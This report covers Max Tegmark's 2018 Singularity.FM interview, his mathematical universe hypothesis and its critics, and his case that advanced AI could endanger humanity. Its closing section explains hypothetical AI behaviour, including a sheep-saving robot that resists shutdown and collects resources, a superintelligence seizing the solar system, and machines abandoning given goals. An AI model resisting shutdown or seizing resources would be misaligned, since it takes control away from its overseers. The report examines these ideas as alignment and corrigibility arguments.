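# Max Tegmark on Singularity.FM: the mathematical universe, the risk from advanced AI and the Future of Life Institute

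## The interview, its date and its subjects

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of popular books on the nature of reality and on artificial intelligence (AI). On 15 June 2018 Nikola Danaylov, a futurist in Toronto, published a 90-minute conversation with him as episode 224 of the podcast Singularity.FM, under the title "Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0: What We Do Makes a Difference". The subjects included how mathematics relates to reality, the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

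Much of the 2018 interview looks back. Tegmark's first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, came out in January 2014 and the Future of Life Institute began work the same year, so both were about four years old by then. The occasion for the interview was his second book, *Life 3.0*, which was still new when he discussed it in the institute's podcast *Life 3.0* (2017), dated 29 August 2017. Danaylov does not seem to have interviewed him when the first book came out. Neither the show's numbered list, in Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast*, nor Danaylov's dated list, in *Singularity.FM*, includes Tegmark's name in the episodes from 2013 to 2015. Danaylov posted the interview as audio and video without a transcript, so this account relies on his written summary and on Tegmark's words elsewhere.

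Danaylov was born in Bulgaria, studied politics, philosophy and economics in Toronto, and wrote a master's thesis on security and machine intelligence. He started the show in 2009 and often goes by the nickname Socrates. According to his website, Singularity Weblog, he has recorded more than 300 conversations, with guests such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The podcast was still called Singularity 1on1 in September 2016, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published his appeal for funding (IEET, 2016). Danaylov does more than promote the idea in the show's name. His episode with the linguist Noam Chomsky is titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!", and in an episode of his own he criticizes Singularity University, where he had been a student.

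Tegmark told Naff, in *COSMIC QUEST*, that he took a first degree in economics because he worried about "how stupidly we were managing our planet" and thought the best way to influence people was through their wallets. He lost faith in economics, read a memoir by the physicist Richard Feynman, and switched to physics. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1994, then taught at the University of Pennsylvania and moved to MIT in 2004. His mainstream work is in precision cosmology, which measures the universe's history and contents using maps of galaxies and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. His work on galaxy clustering with the Sloan Digital Sky Survey shared the journal *Science*'s "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003.

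In the 2010s he turned his research towards machine learning, though he was interested in where AI might lead before he wrote either book. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, noted with some surprise that Tegmark had joined the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Five days before Danaylov's episode, Wiggers (2018), in *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, ranked him among the foremost thinkers in AI. That was probably generous, since his scientific reputation still rested mostly on cosmology.

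### The subjects, in order

Danaylov (2018), in *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0*, lists twelve subjects, presumably in the order of the talk. The first are curiosity and being a scientist. Tegmark has long held that young physicists should split their time between respectable problems and questions at the edge of the discipline, as he told Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2014). Reality and mathematics come next. Tegmark thinks the physical world consists of mathematics and is not just described by it.

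The conversation then turns to intelligence, AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. A program that beats every chess player but does nothing else is not AGI. Strictly, a system that outperforms people at most tasks but fails at a few that anyone can manage is not AGI either. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition in 1997. He meant a mind that far outperforms the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. He left open what such a mind would run on and whether it would be conscious.

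The fourth subject is the technological singularity, a large part of which is how quickly AGI might lead to superintelligence. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen definitions of the term and left the seventeenth for readers to supply. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of accelerating technology approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The statistician I. J. Good never used the word "singularity", but he described a mechanism for it, which he named an "intelligence explosion". If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it can design a better machine, which can do the same again. In 1983 the novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word to the creation of such machines and emphasized prediction,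 arguing that our models of the future stop working past that point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a co-founder of the institute whose board Tegmark joined, sorted these ideas into three schools (accelerating change, an event horizon for prediction, and the intelligence explosion) and argued that many of the definitions contradict one another. Kurzweil, for example, extends current trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Vinge thinks forecasting stops working. Danaylov prefers Vinge's definition combined with Good's mechanism. This report uses the term in a similar way, to mean a point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to follow or predict. Danaylov also concedes that the term may mainly show, or hide, our ignorance. According to AISafety.info, researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under control now seldom use it.

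The fifth subject is *Life 3.0*, whose title is Tegmark's name for life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. The two men then discussed populating the universe, an idea Tegmark had been making the case for since at least the first book. He told Naff that nothing in the laws of physics prevents life from spreading from Earth, and he put the room available at 10⁵⁷ times the volume we have now, with billions of years to use it.

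The next subjects are two other thinkers' views of the far future. Frank Tipler, a physicist whom Danaylov had interviewed in October 2013, argues that life will eventually take over the cosmos and reach unlimited computing power as the universe collapses, a final state he named the Omega Point. Robin Hanson, an economist, describes in *The Age of Em* an economy in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Danaylov pairs Hanson's book with "the inevitability of our future", and he had headed the Tipler interview with the claim that physics makes the singularity inevitable. His title for the Tegmark episode suggests the opposite, and Tegmark probably argued against inevitability, as he does in his other interviews.

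Danaylov and Tegmark then explained why each had gone vegan. Danaylov advocates vegan living on his website. In *The Mathematical Reality of Reality*, a Motherboard interview about his first book, Tegmark had said that if consciousness is information processed in a certain way, science should one day be able to establish whether a cow feels pain. This view of consciousness is not in itself a reason to give up meat, though it could lead to one.

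The last three subjects are the Future of Life Institute, "human stupidity and nuclear war", and technological unemployment, in which machines eliminate jobs faster than new jobs appear. Danaylov had already devoted an episode to technological unemployment in 2015, with the writer Martin Ford.

### Nuclear war and the meaning of "existential"

The phrase about stupidity is close to Tegmark's own statement to Motherboard that the biggest threat to humanity is "our own stupidity". His examples were an accidental nuclear war, synthetic biology out of control, and superintelligent computers in the wrong hands. He guessed that he had about a 60 percent chance of being killed by some human-caused calamity before old age, but didn't show how he got the number. In several interviews that year he complained that more people had heard of the singer Justin Bieber than of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet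 naval officer who refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Whether nuclear war belongs in that category is disputed, and Tegmark debated this with MIRI's then director, Muehlhauser (2014), in *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*. Muehlhauser thought Tegmark's book overrated nuclear war as a "fully existential" danger, since an all-out exchange would be a catastrophe but probably not the end of the species. Tegmark agreed that the explosions alone could not kill everyone, but he was concerned about what would follow. Soot in the atmosphere might lower summer temperatures by about 20°C across most of North America, Europe and Asia, a figure he took from the climate scientist Alan Robock, and harvests would fail. With infrastructure already wrecked,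 nobody could contain the epidemics that come with starvation, or the armed gangs looking for food. He found the reassuring estimates unconvincing because nobody had seriously tried to model these effects acting together.

He also proposed that nobody has to prove something would extinguish humanity for it to count as an existential risk; it is enough to establish reasonable doubt about the claim that it can't. This low bar works as a test for what deserves study, and Tegmark is right that a danger isn't small just because nobody has modelled it. But Muehlhauser's underlying question was how nuclear war compares with engineered pathogens or AI when money and attention are limited, and answering that requires at least rough probabilities.

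### What interviewers asked in 2014

Four years earlier, interviewers asked Tegmark more about physics and mathematics than about AI. Nautilus published twenty questions to him on 3 January 2014, the month the first book appeared. The first four are about time, later ones cover infinity, randomness and his work with the physicist John Wheeler, and none is about AI. The following month, Plus' *It's all maths!* (2014) introduced him through the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure, with a comparison to computer-game characters who wake up inside a world of code and refuse to believe it. Even Muehlhauser, whose institute existed to work on AI risk, asked four questions about scientific method, physics and mathematics before his last two, which were about extinction.

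The change is visible within the year. On 20 August 2014 Tegmark took questions from the public on Reddit, and the announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* (2014), already listed AI safety alongside physics. By 25 August 2017 a public radio programme was asking him about work, justice and society under advanced AI, in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). In Danaylov's 2018 list, mathematics is one of twelve subjects. That count is weak evidence of the change, because it doesn't measure how long each subject was discussed, and a host whose show is about the singularity would steer almost any guest towards AI.

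### "Us giving meaning to our universe"

Danaylov's favourite line was Tegmark's remark that the universe does not give meaning to us; "it is us giving meaning to our universe." Tegmark used nearly the same words to Naff in spring 2014, and he expressed an early form of the idea in his contribution to Edge's *WHAT ARE YOU OPTIMISTIC ABOUT?* (2007), a collection of short essays by scientists.

Tegmark's argument for the slogan is that galaxies are beautiful only to someone who can see them, so whatever meaning they have comes from observers. He guesses that humans are the only beings in the observable universe to have built telescopes. In the Edge essay, he reasons that advanced civilisations would not all choose to stay quiet. Once one of them began sending out self-replicating probes, the others could not safely ignore it, and we would expect to see some sign. If we are alone in this sense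 and destroy ourselves, the universe loses its meaning. This conclusion depends mostly on the guess about telescopes, which Tegmark presents as a guess. If other astronomers exist somewhere, human extinction would still be terrible, but someone would be left to see the galaxies.

In the 2014 version, Tegmark contrasted this with the view of Lawrence Krauss, a physicist he described as believing that we are pointless and that nothing we do matters. Danaylov says that earlier episodes of the show, including Krauss's, came up in 2018, so Tegmark may well have drawn the contrast again.

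Tegmark thinks there are probably parallel universes, some with exact copies of each of us, so Naff asked him whether civilisation would just carry on elsewhere if a large meteor wiped it out here. Tegmark gave two answers. We don't know for sure that the copies exist, so we have to take seriously even a small chance that all life would end for good. And if they do exist, they will tend to decide as we do, so self-destructive thinking here means self-destructive thinking in many places at once. The second answer works better for nuclear war than for a meteor strike, which nobody chooses, although neglecting to watch for meteors is a choice too. The first covers every kind of disaster, but it is weaker the more confident one is in parallel universes, and Tegmark told Naff in the same interview that he would bet a good deal of money on all four kinds of parallel universe he distinguishes.

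## The hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure

Tegmark has argued since the 1990s that the physical world consists of mathematics. The most ambitious of the four kinds of parallel universe he would bet on follows from this claim. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) derived the claim from the external reality hypothesis (ERH), which holds that a physical reality exists completely independent of humans. Most physicists already accept the ERH. Tegmark concluded that this reality is a mathematical structure and is not merely described by mathematics, which he calls the mathematical universe hypothesis (MUH). If the derivation works, anyone who accepts the ERH must also accept the MUH.

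### From an independent reality to a mathematical one

Tegmark argues that if reality doesn't depend on people, a complete theory of everything must also make sense to aliens who share none of our concepts. Words like "particle" and "observation" would mean nothing to them. Such a theory would therefore contain no "baggage", his term for the human concepts that connect a theory's equations to what people observe. Textbook quantum mechanics has some baggage, since it consists of equations plus postulates in plain English, and medicine is nearly all baggage.

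A theory without baggage can only list things that have no properties except their relations to one another. Logicians call this a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract entities with relations between them. One of Tegmark's examples has two elements and a single operation, and he writes it in three ways.

| With numbers | With letters | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | even and even make even |
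| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | odd and odd make even |

Replacing 0 with e, 1 with a and + with × turns every line in the first column into the line beside it. The symbols are only labels for a structure with two elements. Combining the first with either element leaves that element unchanged, and combining the second with itself gives the first. Tegmark encodes this structure as the string of digits 11220000110. The digits record one set, one relation, two elements and two inputs, then three zeros for the types of the inputs and output, and finally the results 0, 1, 1, 0.

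Mathematicians call two structures isomorphic if their elements can be paired off so that every relation matches. Tegmark holds that isomorphic structures are the same structure, because they have nothing else in which they could differ. He concludes that if a mathematical structure matches physical reality perfectly, reality is that structure. Most of the later dispute is about this step. Isomorphism is a relation between structures, so applying it to the physical world already treats the world as a structure.

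### Birds and frogs

A mathematical structure never changes and has no location in time, which seems incompatible with a world where things happen. Tegmark answers that the structure looks different to a mathematician studying it from outside (the bird's view) than to an observer living inside it (the frog's view).

Tegmark's *Shut up and calculate* (2007), a shorter version of the argument written for *New Scientist*, uses the Moon as an example. The frog sees the Moon going round the Earth. The bird sees all of history at once, with time as one more dimension, so the Earth is a long strand and the Moon is another strand winding around it, like two pieces of spaghetti twisted together. Nothing moves in this picture. The frog is a very thick bundle of strands, tangled in a way that stores and processes information, and Tegmark supposes that this produces the feeling of time passing.

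He doesn't claim to know how to work out the frog's view from the bird's in general, though he considers this one of the most important questions in theoretical physics. He suggests starting with a structure's symmetries. For example, mathematicians can define three-dimensional space with a special point, the origin. Physical space doesn't seem to have one, so that structure has an extra feature that rules it out as ours.

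### Four levels of parallel universe

Tegmark sorts parallel universes into four levels, and each needs its own assumption:

- Level I is space so distant that its light has not had time to reach us. The laws there are the same but matter started out in a different arrangement. The assumption is that space is infinite and matter fills it randomly enough for every arrangement to occur somewhere. Tegmark puts the nearest identical copy of you about 10^(10^29) metres away.
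- Level II consists of regions with other effective laws, such as different particles or constants. It assumes that inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion, created many such regions, and that the fundamental equations allow many stable outcomes. String theory may allow 10^500.
- Level III consists of the branches of quantum mechanics. It assumes that the quantum state of the universe always evolves smoothly and never collapses to a single result, so that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch.
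- Level IV consists of other mathematical structures, with different fundamental equations. It assumes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing.

Tegmark described Level I as fairly uncontroversial. The Cambridge philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield was more careful in *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014). He agreed that inflation is the orthodox view of the early universe, but pointed out that it would have happened at energies far beyond those at which anyone has tested the relevant physics.

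The MUH implies Level IV. If our universe is only a mathematical structure, it has nothing extra that makes it real while other structures remain mere ideas, so they are all real in the same sense. Tegmark's former collaborator John Wheeler liked to ask why our universe follows these equations and not others, and Tegmark answers that the others hold in other universes. His argument also assumes that all mathematical structures exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. Many mathematicians believe that, but it isn't part of the ERH.

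Tegmark also thinks that a multiverse can be simpler than a single universe. A short computer program can list all the whole numbers, while a typical hundred-digit number takes about a hundred digits to specify. Likewise, describing everything in our observable universe might take 10^100 bits, but he estimates that about a thousand would describe all of Level I. Level IV needs none because it leaves nothing out.

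### Being a structure and having one

Butterfield accepts both the external reality hypothesis (ERH) and the claim that reality must have a description free of anything subjective. He thinks it follows only that the world instantiates a mathematical structure, in the way that Max instantiates tallness without being tallness. Butterfield's own family is an instance of various abstract structures, but its members have masses and temperatures, which no pure structure has.

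Butterfield thinks Tegmark's best defence would be to deny that physical properties have any nature beyond their relations to other properties, but he offers a counterexample. Suppose one particle has a charge of +3 coulombs and another has −2. If the signs were swapped, the particles would behave exactly as before, and positive charge plays the same role in the laws as negative charge. Yet the two arrangements are different, he argues, so there must be more to charge than its relations.

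The example is weaker than it looks, and Butterfield doesn't claim it is conclusive. If only the charges in one room change sign, the room's relations to everything outside it also change, which is enough to explain the difference. If every charge in the universe changes sign, Tegmark can reply that this is the same universe with the labels exchanged, like writing e for 0.

Scott Aaronson (2014), a theoretical computer scientist, had the same reservation in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*. He was happy to say that the world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure but not that it is one. Tegmark replied in the comments by asking what additional properties such a world could have, and whether they wouldn't be completely unobservable by definition.

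They would be undetectable, but that doesn't show that they don't exist. Tegmark began with a reality that is independent of human observers, so it is odd for him to dismiss a feature of it because no observer could detect it. He can still appeal to simplicity, and some philosophers hold that the world consists entirely of relations. But then the MUH depends on the ERH and also on that view, which far fewer physicists accept.

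*Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (Jannes, 2009) challenges the same step with an example from mechanics. A perfect spring and an imperfect one move differently, but if each moves in only one dimension, a suitable choice of coordinates gives both exactly the same equations. Jannes concludes that the mathematics doesn't capture all of the physics. However, the new coordinates discard the relation between the spring and an ordinary ruler, and a structure that described the whole universe would include the rulers. Jannes also acknowledges that this change of coordinates generally fails to make the equations match in two or more dimensions.

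He also doubts that mathematics is free of baggage. Chimpanzees can learn to add with digits, and one parrot seems to have grasped something like zero, but no non-human animal we know of understands advanced mathematics. He infers that mathematics is probably partly a human construction. What animals understand is poor evidence of what a cleverer species would understand, but he is right that Tegmark assumes mathematics is free of baggage.

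Natal (2024), a more recent critic, objects in *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* that equivalence is not identity, because to call "these two things" identical you have to start with two. That argument would also rule out true identities, like that of the morning star and the evening star, which astronomers named separately before finding that both were Venus. Natal's distinction between a truth and an instance of it is stronger. The fact that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't put two rocks next to each other. To Tegmark's comparison of us with computer-game characters, Natal replies that a game still runs on a physical computer, and asks for an example that needs no hardware. Tegmark can't offer one besides the universe, since on his view it is the only such example.

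### Contradictions and computability

The physicist Don Page called it logical nonsense for all mathematical structures to exist together, because they can contradict one another. For example, spacetime might exist according to one structure but not according to another. Tegmark replied that structures don't assert anything. One contains spacetime and another doesn't, just as one house may have a cellar and another not. Any two structures can be placed side by side in a larger one, with no relations between them, and an observer in either half would never notice the other.

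Level IV also doesn't contain everything that people can imagine. Tegmark considers the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". Without its baggage, it means only that there are three elements and that the first has a certain relation to the other two. The idea of omnipotence is lost, and anyone who wanted to restore it would have to define it entirely through further relations. This is a good answer to the charge that Level IV allows anything, and Page's objection also seems to fail.

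Tegmark found a worry based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems harder to dismiss, and the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin had raised it too. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecidable and cannot prove its own consistency. The worry is that if the universe is a mathematical structure, it might be incomplete or even inconsistent.

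Tegmark's example is the relation "there is a pair of twin primes larger than n". Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, like 11 and 13. A program can search upwards from n and stop when it finds a pair. If the pairs run out, it searches forever, and in 2007 nobody knew a method certain to finish for every n. For some other relations, no such method can exist. Tegmark suspects that relations of this sort aren't properly defined, and that a structure built on them may not exist.

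He therefore added the computable universe hypothesis (CUH), which says that the relations defining our universe can all be computed in finitely many steps. Each computable structure has a finite description, so they could all go on one numbered list. Level IV as a whole has infinitely many defining relations and is not on the list, which avoids the paradoxes of a collection that contains itself.

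Requiring the universe to be computable conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics. These theories treat space, time or field strengths as continuous, and a typical point on a continuous line takes infinitely many digits to specify, so no computation could finish reading it. One way out is to keep only algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but then physicists lose the exponential function and much of calculus. The other is to suppose that the continuum is an approximation, just as a smooth fluid approximates a collection of atoms. Tegmark noted in 2007 that nobody had measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits. Even with better instruments, no finite number of digits can establish that a quantity is truly continuous.

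Szudzik's *The Computable Universe Hypothesis* (2012) uses the same name for a more modest idea, that a computer could calculate every observable quantity from the state of the universe. Since instruments have limited precision, he represents the Earth's position in its orbit as a range of angles, not an exact number. By allowing ever narrower ranges, he gets continuous motion from a computable model. Requiring computable predictions therefore seems less restrictive than Tegmark's version suggests. Szudzik's approach doesn't help with the stronger claim that the universe itself has only computable relations.

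### How likely is a universe?

To make predictions from a multiverse, physicists need to know how likely an observer is to be in one part of it or another. Assigning these probabilities when there are infinitely many observers is called the measure problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected to Tegmark's early suggestion that all mathematical structures have equal weight. His objection holds for an infinite numbered list of structures, because equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. If each structure had a probability of one in a million, two million of them would add up to 2, and any smaller positive probability would also exceed 1 once enough structures were included. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

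In the 2007 paper Tegmark considers giving universes unequal weights, as Schmidhuber had advocated for computer programs. A universe whose description is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the descriptions are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler universes get more weight, which might help explain why our laws of physics are fairly simple.

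But the weights depend on the code, because a different convention makes some descriptions longer and others shorter. Tegmark admits that there is no obvious candidate for the right convention. Aaronson illustrates the difficulty by asking what share of Level IV consists of worlds that are empty except for one cube. The answer depends on which programming language we use to describe them, whether a cube needs faces or only edges, and whether two programs for the same cube count as one universe or two.

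Vilenkin had also raised the measure problem, and Tegmark replied that physicists haven't solved it even for Level II, so it is hardly an objection to Level IV in particular. It is still unsolved. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains it using "Boltzmann brains", isolated brains with false memories that would very occasionally form by chance in empty space. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, but a universe that expands forever would produce infinitely many of these brains, so a naive count implies that you are one.

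Tegmark's reply is insufficient. A physical theory is at least supposed to determine how often each kind of region forms at Level II, but at Level IV every theory is itself a member of the collection, so there is no separate theory to determine the probabilities.

### The reviews of 2014 and the predictions

The idea already had a long and difficult history when Tegmark wrote his book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Three journals rejected his original paper before Wheeler helped him place it in a fourth, according to a blog post, also titled *Our Mathematical Universe*, that the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit (2014) published alongside his *Wall Street Journal* review. Woit thought the result was "grandiose nonsense" and was baffled that other reviewers treated it with respect.

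Many reviewers separated the writing from the thesis. Aaronson recommended the book to everyone interested in science but found the MUH "basically devoid of content". Sullivan (2014), reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, called it "sometimes delightful but often annoying", though he had rarely if ever seen inflation explained so clearly. The *Science News* review praised its "fascinating speculation, presented engagingly". The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2014), in *Opinion 138*, also found the book both fascinating and annoying, and thought Tegmark had the relation between mathematics and physics backwards. Tegmark responded to the hostile reviews in a *Scientific American* guest post, *Are Parallel Universes Unscientific Nonsense?*, where he complained that many people instinctively dislike parallel universes.

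Tegmark has always maintained that the hypothesis is testable. He argues that we don't need to observe other universes, just as we don't need to see inside a black hole to trust general relativity, because a theory only has to make some predictions we can check. He is right, so whether the MUH is testable depends on whether it makes any such predictions.

Tegmark's main prediction is that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. They have done so since Galileo, and after the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote in the 1960s about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics, they found more in the standard model of particle physics. Tegmark knows of no other compelling explanation for these regularities. Woit answered that the prediction tests only whether physical laws are mathematical and has nothing to do with Level IV. Jannes would expect the same discoveries if mathematics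 were just a very flexible language, and he points out that differential equations also work in economics, though nobody thinks the economy consists of them. Aaronson wondered how we could recognise a failure, since a long enough string of bits can describe anything.

Aaronson does find it striking that the laws of physics are simple, and that structures mathematicians studied for their own reasons keep turning up in physics. This might have supported the MUH if the hypothesis had ruled out ugly laws. But as Aaronson complains, Tegmark can count elegant laws as evidence that the universe is mathematical, and ugly ones as evidence that ours is a random pick from all the structures that allow life. The regularities therefore barely favour the MUH over more ordinary views.

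Tegmark also predicts that our universe should be typical of those that contain observers. He reported early calculations in which the amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos were fairly typical, and acknowledged that they used questionable assumptions. A very untypical value would count against a multiverse. These calculations vary a few quantities and keep the rest of physics fixed, so they are relevant to Level II. Doing the same for Level IV would first require solving the measure problem.

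The riskiest claim is that nothing happens at random, because a mathematical structure never changes. Tegmark says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute the MUH. Quantum mechanics looks like a counterexample, but he answers it with Level III, in which every measurement result occurs in some branch. If you measured a long series of particles that each give 0 or 1 with equal chance, the branches together would contain every possible sequence of digits. The mathematician Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all infinite sequences of this kind have the digit frequencies expected of coin tosses. Nearly every observer would therefore see what looks like chance, although the whole is completely determined.

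This is ingenious, but it also means that no record of results, however random it looks, could count against him. A test would have to address whether the branches exist. Some physicists have proposed that quantum states really collapse at random, and their theories predict small departures from standard quantum mechanics that experiments could detect. Finding one would seriously undermine the MUH. If experiments found none, that would support Level III, but plenty of physicists accept Level III without believing that the universe is made of mathematics.

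## The argument that advanced AI could end humanity

The last chapter of *Our Mathematical Universe* turns from mathematics to the survival of the human species. Tegmark told Naff that he included it because we "keep playing Russian roulette with our entire civilization". Advanced AI was one of several dangers he had in mind in 2014. By the time he spoke to Danaylov in 2018, he had written a whole book about AI and worked out an argument that a machine much more intelligent than people would get its way, so we might not survive if its goals differed from ours.

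### From the last chapter to *Life 3.0*

The chapter has a chart of the ways humanity might die out. In the 2014 interview for MIRI, Muehlhauser wanted to replace "global pandemic" with "synthetic biology" and add an entry for molecular nanotechnology. The two men hardly discussed AI, because they already agreed about it. Tegmark said the scientists he knew who doubted the argument didn't dispute any particular step, but had never been interested enough to learn it. He also blamed the habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd. He thought a film more realistic than the third *Terminator* might teach people to fear AI, as *The Day After* had taught them to fear nuclear weapons.

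This explanation doesn't cover Noam Chomsky, who had rejected the singularity on Danaylov's show the previous October, or Robin Hanson, who later attacked Tegmark's argument in detail.

On 1 May 2014 Tegmark published the warning in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They added that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last, a passage highlighted in The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014).

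Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes a version of the argument that compares advanced AI to aliens who text us that they will arrive in a few decades. We wouldn't just reply that we'll leave the lights on. The comparison assumes that something is coming, which doubters deny. The four men had a better point about how little effort was going into the problem, since they could name only a few small non-profits doing serious research on it. Russell's name also mattered because he had co-written a well-known AI textbook, so nobody could dismiss him as a physicist speaking outside his field.

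*Life 3.0* (2017) sets out the argument at book length and opens with a story, which Hanson retells in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A small team launches a program designed only to program AI systems. It redesigns itself four times in five hours. Five hours later it can earn money by doing half the jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Within three days it is making world-class animated films, and no other team has anything close to it. Over the next few months it takes over the news media, education and eventually the world.

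### From intelligence to danger

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that consciousness isn't part of the definition. Intelligence can't be captured by a single number, because there are many kinds of goals and a machine can be superb at Go but useless at everything else.

Defined this way, intelligence doesn't depend on biological material. Tegmark says he is made of the same kinds of quarks as a water bottle, and is smarter only because his are arranged to process information. No law of physics prevents people from building something smarter still. A reader who rejects the mathematical universe can accept this step, because it relies only on ordinary physics. Impett complains in *Prometheus Wired* that *Life 3.0* treats physical law as the only limit and ignores practical engineering difficulties. That would be a serious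 fault in a dated forecast, but Tegmark is agnostic about when superintelligence might appear, according to TimesLIVE's *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017).

The next step is self-improvement, which can start once machines are better than people at AI research, even if they aren't better at everything. Tegmark's example is Google replacing 40,000 engineers with 40,000 equivalent pieces of software. The time between releases, which is years when people do the work, could then become much shorter, and machines would set the pace of progress.

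Such a machine would be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal, even without malice. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, Tegmark (2017) points out that people flood anthills to build hydroelectric dams without hating ants. He told Fridman that humans drove a rhinoceros species extinct in much the same way. He also gave the reassuring example of two-year-olds, who live among far more intelligent people and are usually fine because their parents' goals are aligned with theirs.

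Tegmark illustrates what a superior opponent is like by inviting readers to download a chess engine and try to beat it. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new machine would start without money, factories or allies and would first have to use its intelligence to get them. That is probably why so much of the story in *Life 3.0* is about Mechanical Turk and animated films.

### A robot that saves sheep

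Tegmark illustrates how a harmless goal can have harmful consequences with a computer game in which a robot has to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf. Nobody programs the robot to care about itself, but it can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid being destroyed. A shorter path to the pasture would give the wolf less time to eat, so the robot also has a reason to explore. It may find a potion that makes it faster and a gun that kills wolves, so it has a reason to collect resources. If someone tried to switch it off, the robot would have the same reason to stop them as it had to avoid the bomb.

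The goal can be almost anything, as long as the machine must keep running to achieve it. Tegmark's larger-scale example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to play Go as well as possible. It would turn the solar system into a computer without regard for anyone living there.

For this argument to work, the robot must also understand that bombs and switches would stop it. Tegmark told Fridman that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has no fear of being turned off because it doesn't understand the concept. The goal also has to be open-ended. A machine that wants to save ten sheep and then stop has much less use for the solar system's resources. So the argument applies to capable machines with ambitious goals and is weak for narrower ones.

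### Learning, adopting and keeping our goals

Tegmark proposes giving a superintelligence goals aligned with ours before anyone releases it. He divides this into getting it to learn our goals, adopt them and retain them, and solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

Learning people's goals is hard because they leave most of what they want unsaid. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine work out goals from behaviour. If it sees a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby, it can't tell from that alone whether she valued the child's life above her own safety, was cold or wanted the exercise. It might be able to tell after watching many people make many decisions.

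A machine that understands our goals still may not adopt them, just as voters can understand a politician's goals without sharing them. Tegmark thinks the time for installing goals could be short, because the machine goes from "too dumb to get you" to "too smart to let you". Children take years to pass between those two points, but a self-improving machine might take hours or days. This worry depends heavily on how fast machines improve. Some researchers want to avoid the problem through corrigibility, which means designing a machine that won't resist if people shut it down and change its goals, even after it becomes superintelligent. This is difficult because, as the sheep robot shows, nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to resist.

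Tegmark has thought most about whether a machine would keep its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would, because changing a goal is a bad way to achieve it. For example, you wouldn't accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would also make you want to kill your family. If Omohundro is right, a friendly machine will try to stay friendly however much it improves itself.

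Tegmark doubted this in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and again in *Life 3.0*. A machine told to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven might learn enough about people to conclude that souls don't exist, which would leave it without a goal. It might also come to understand its own design and disregard the goal we gave it, just as people use contraceptives even though evolution shaped them to reproduce.

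The example of the souls is a good one, but the contraceptives don't support his point. As Tegmark's own paper explains, evolution gave us desires, such as for sex and sweet food, that usually led us to spread our genes, but it never gave us the goal of spreading them. People who use contraceptives still have those desires, so they haven't abandoned a goal they once had. The example shows how training aimed at one goal can instil another, which is the problem of adoption.

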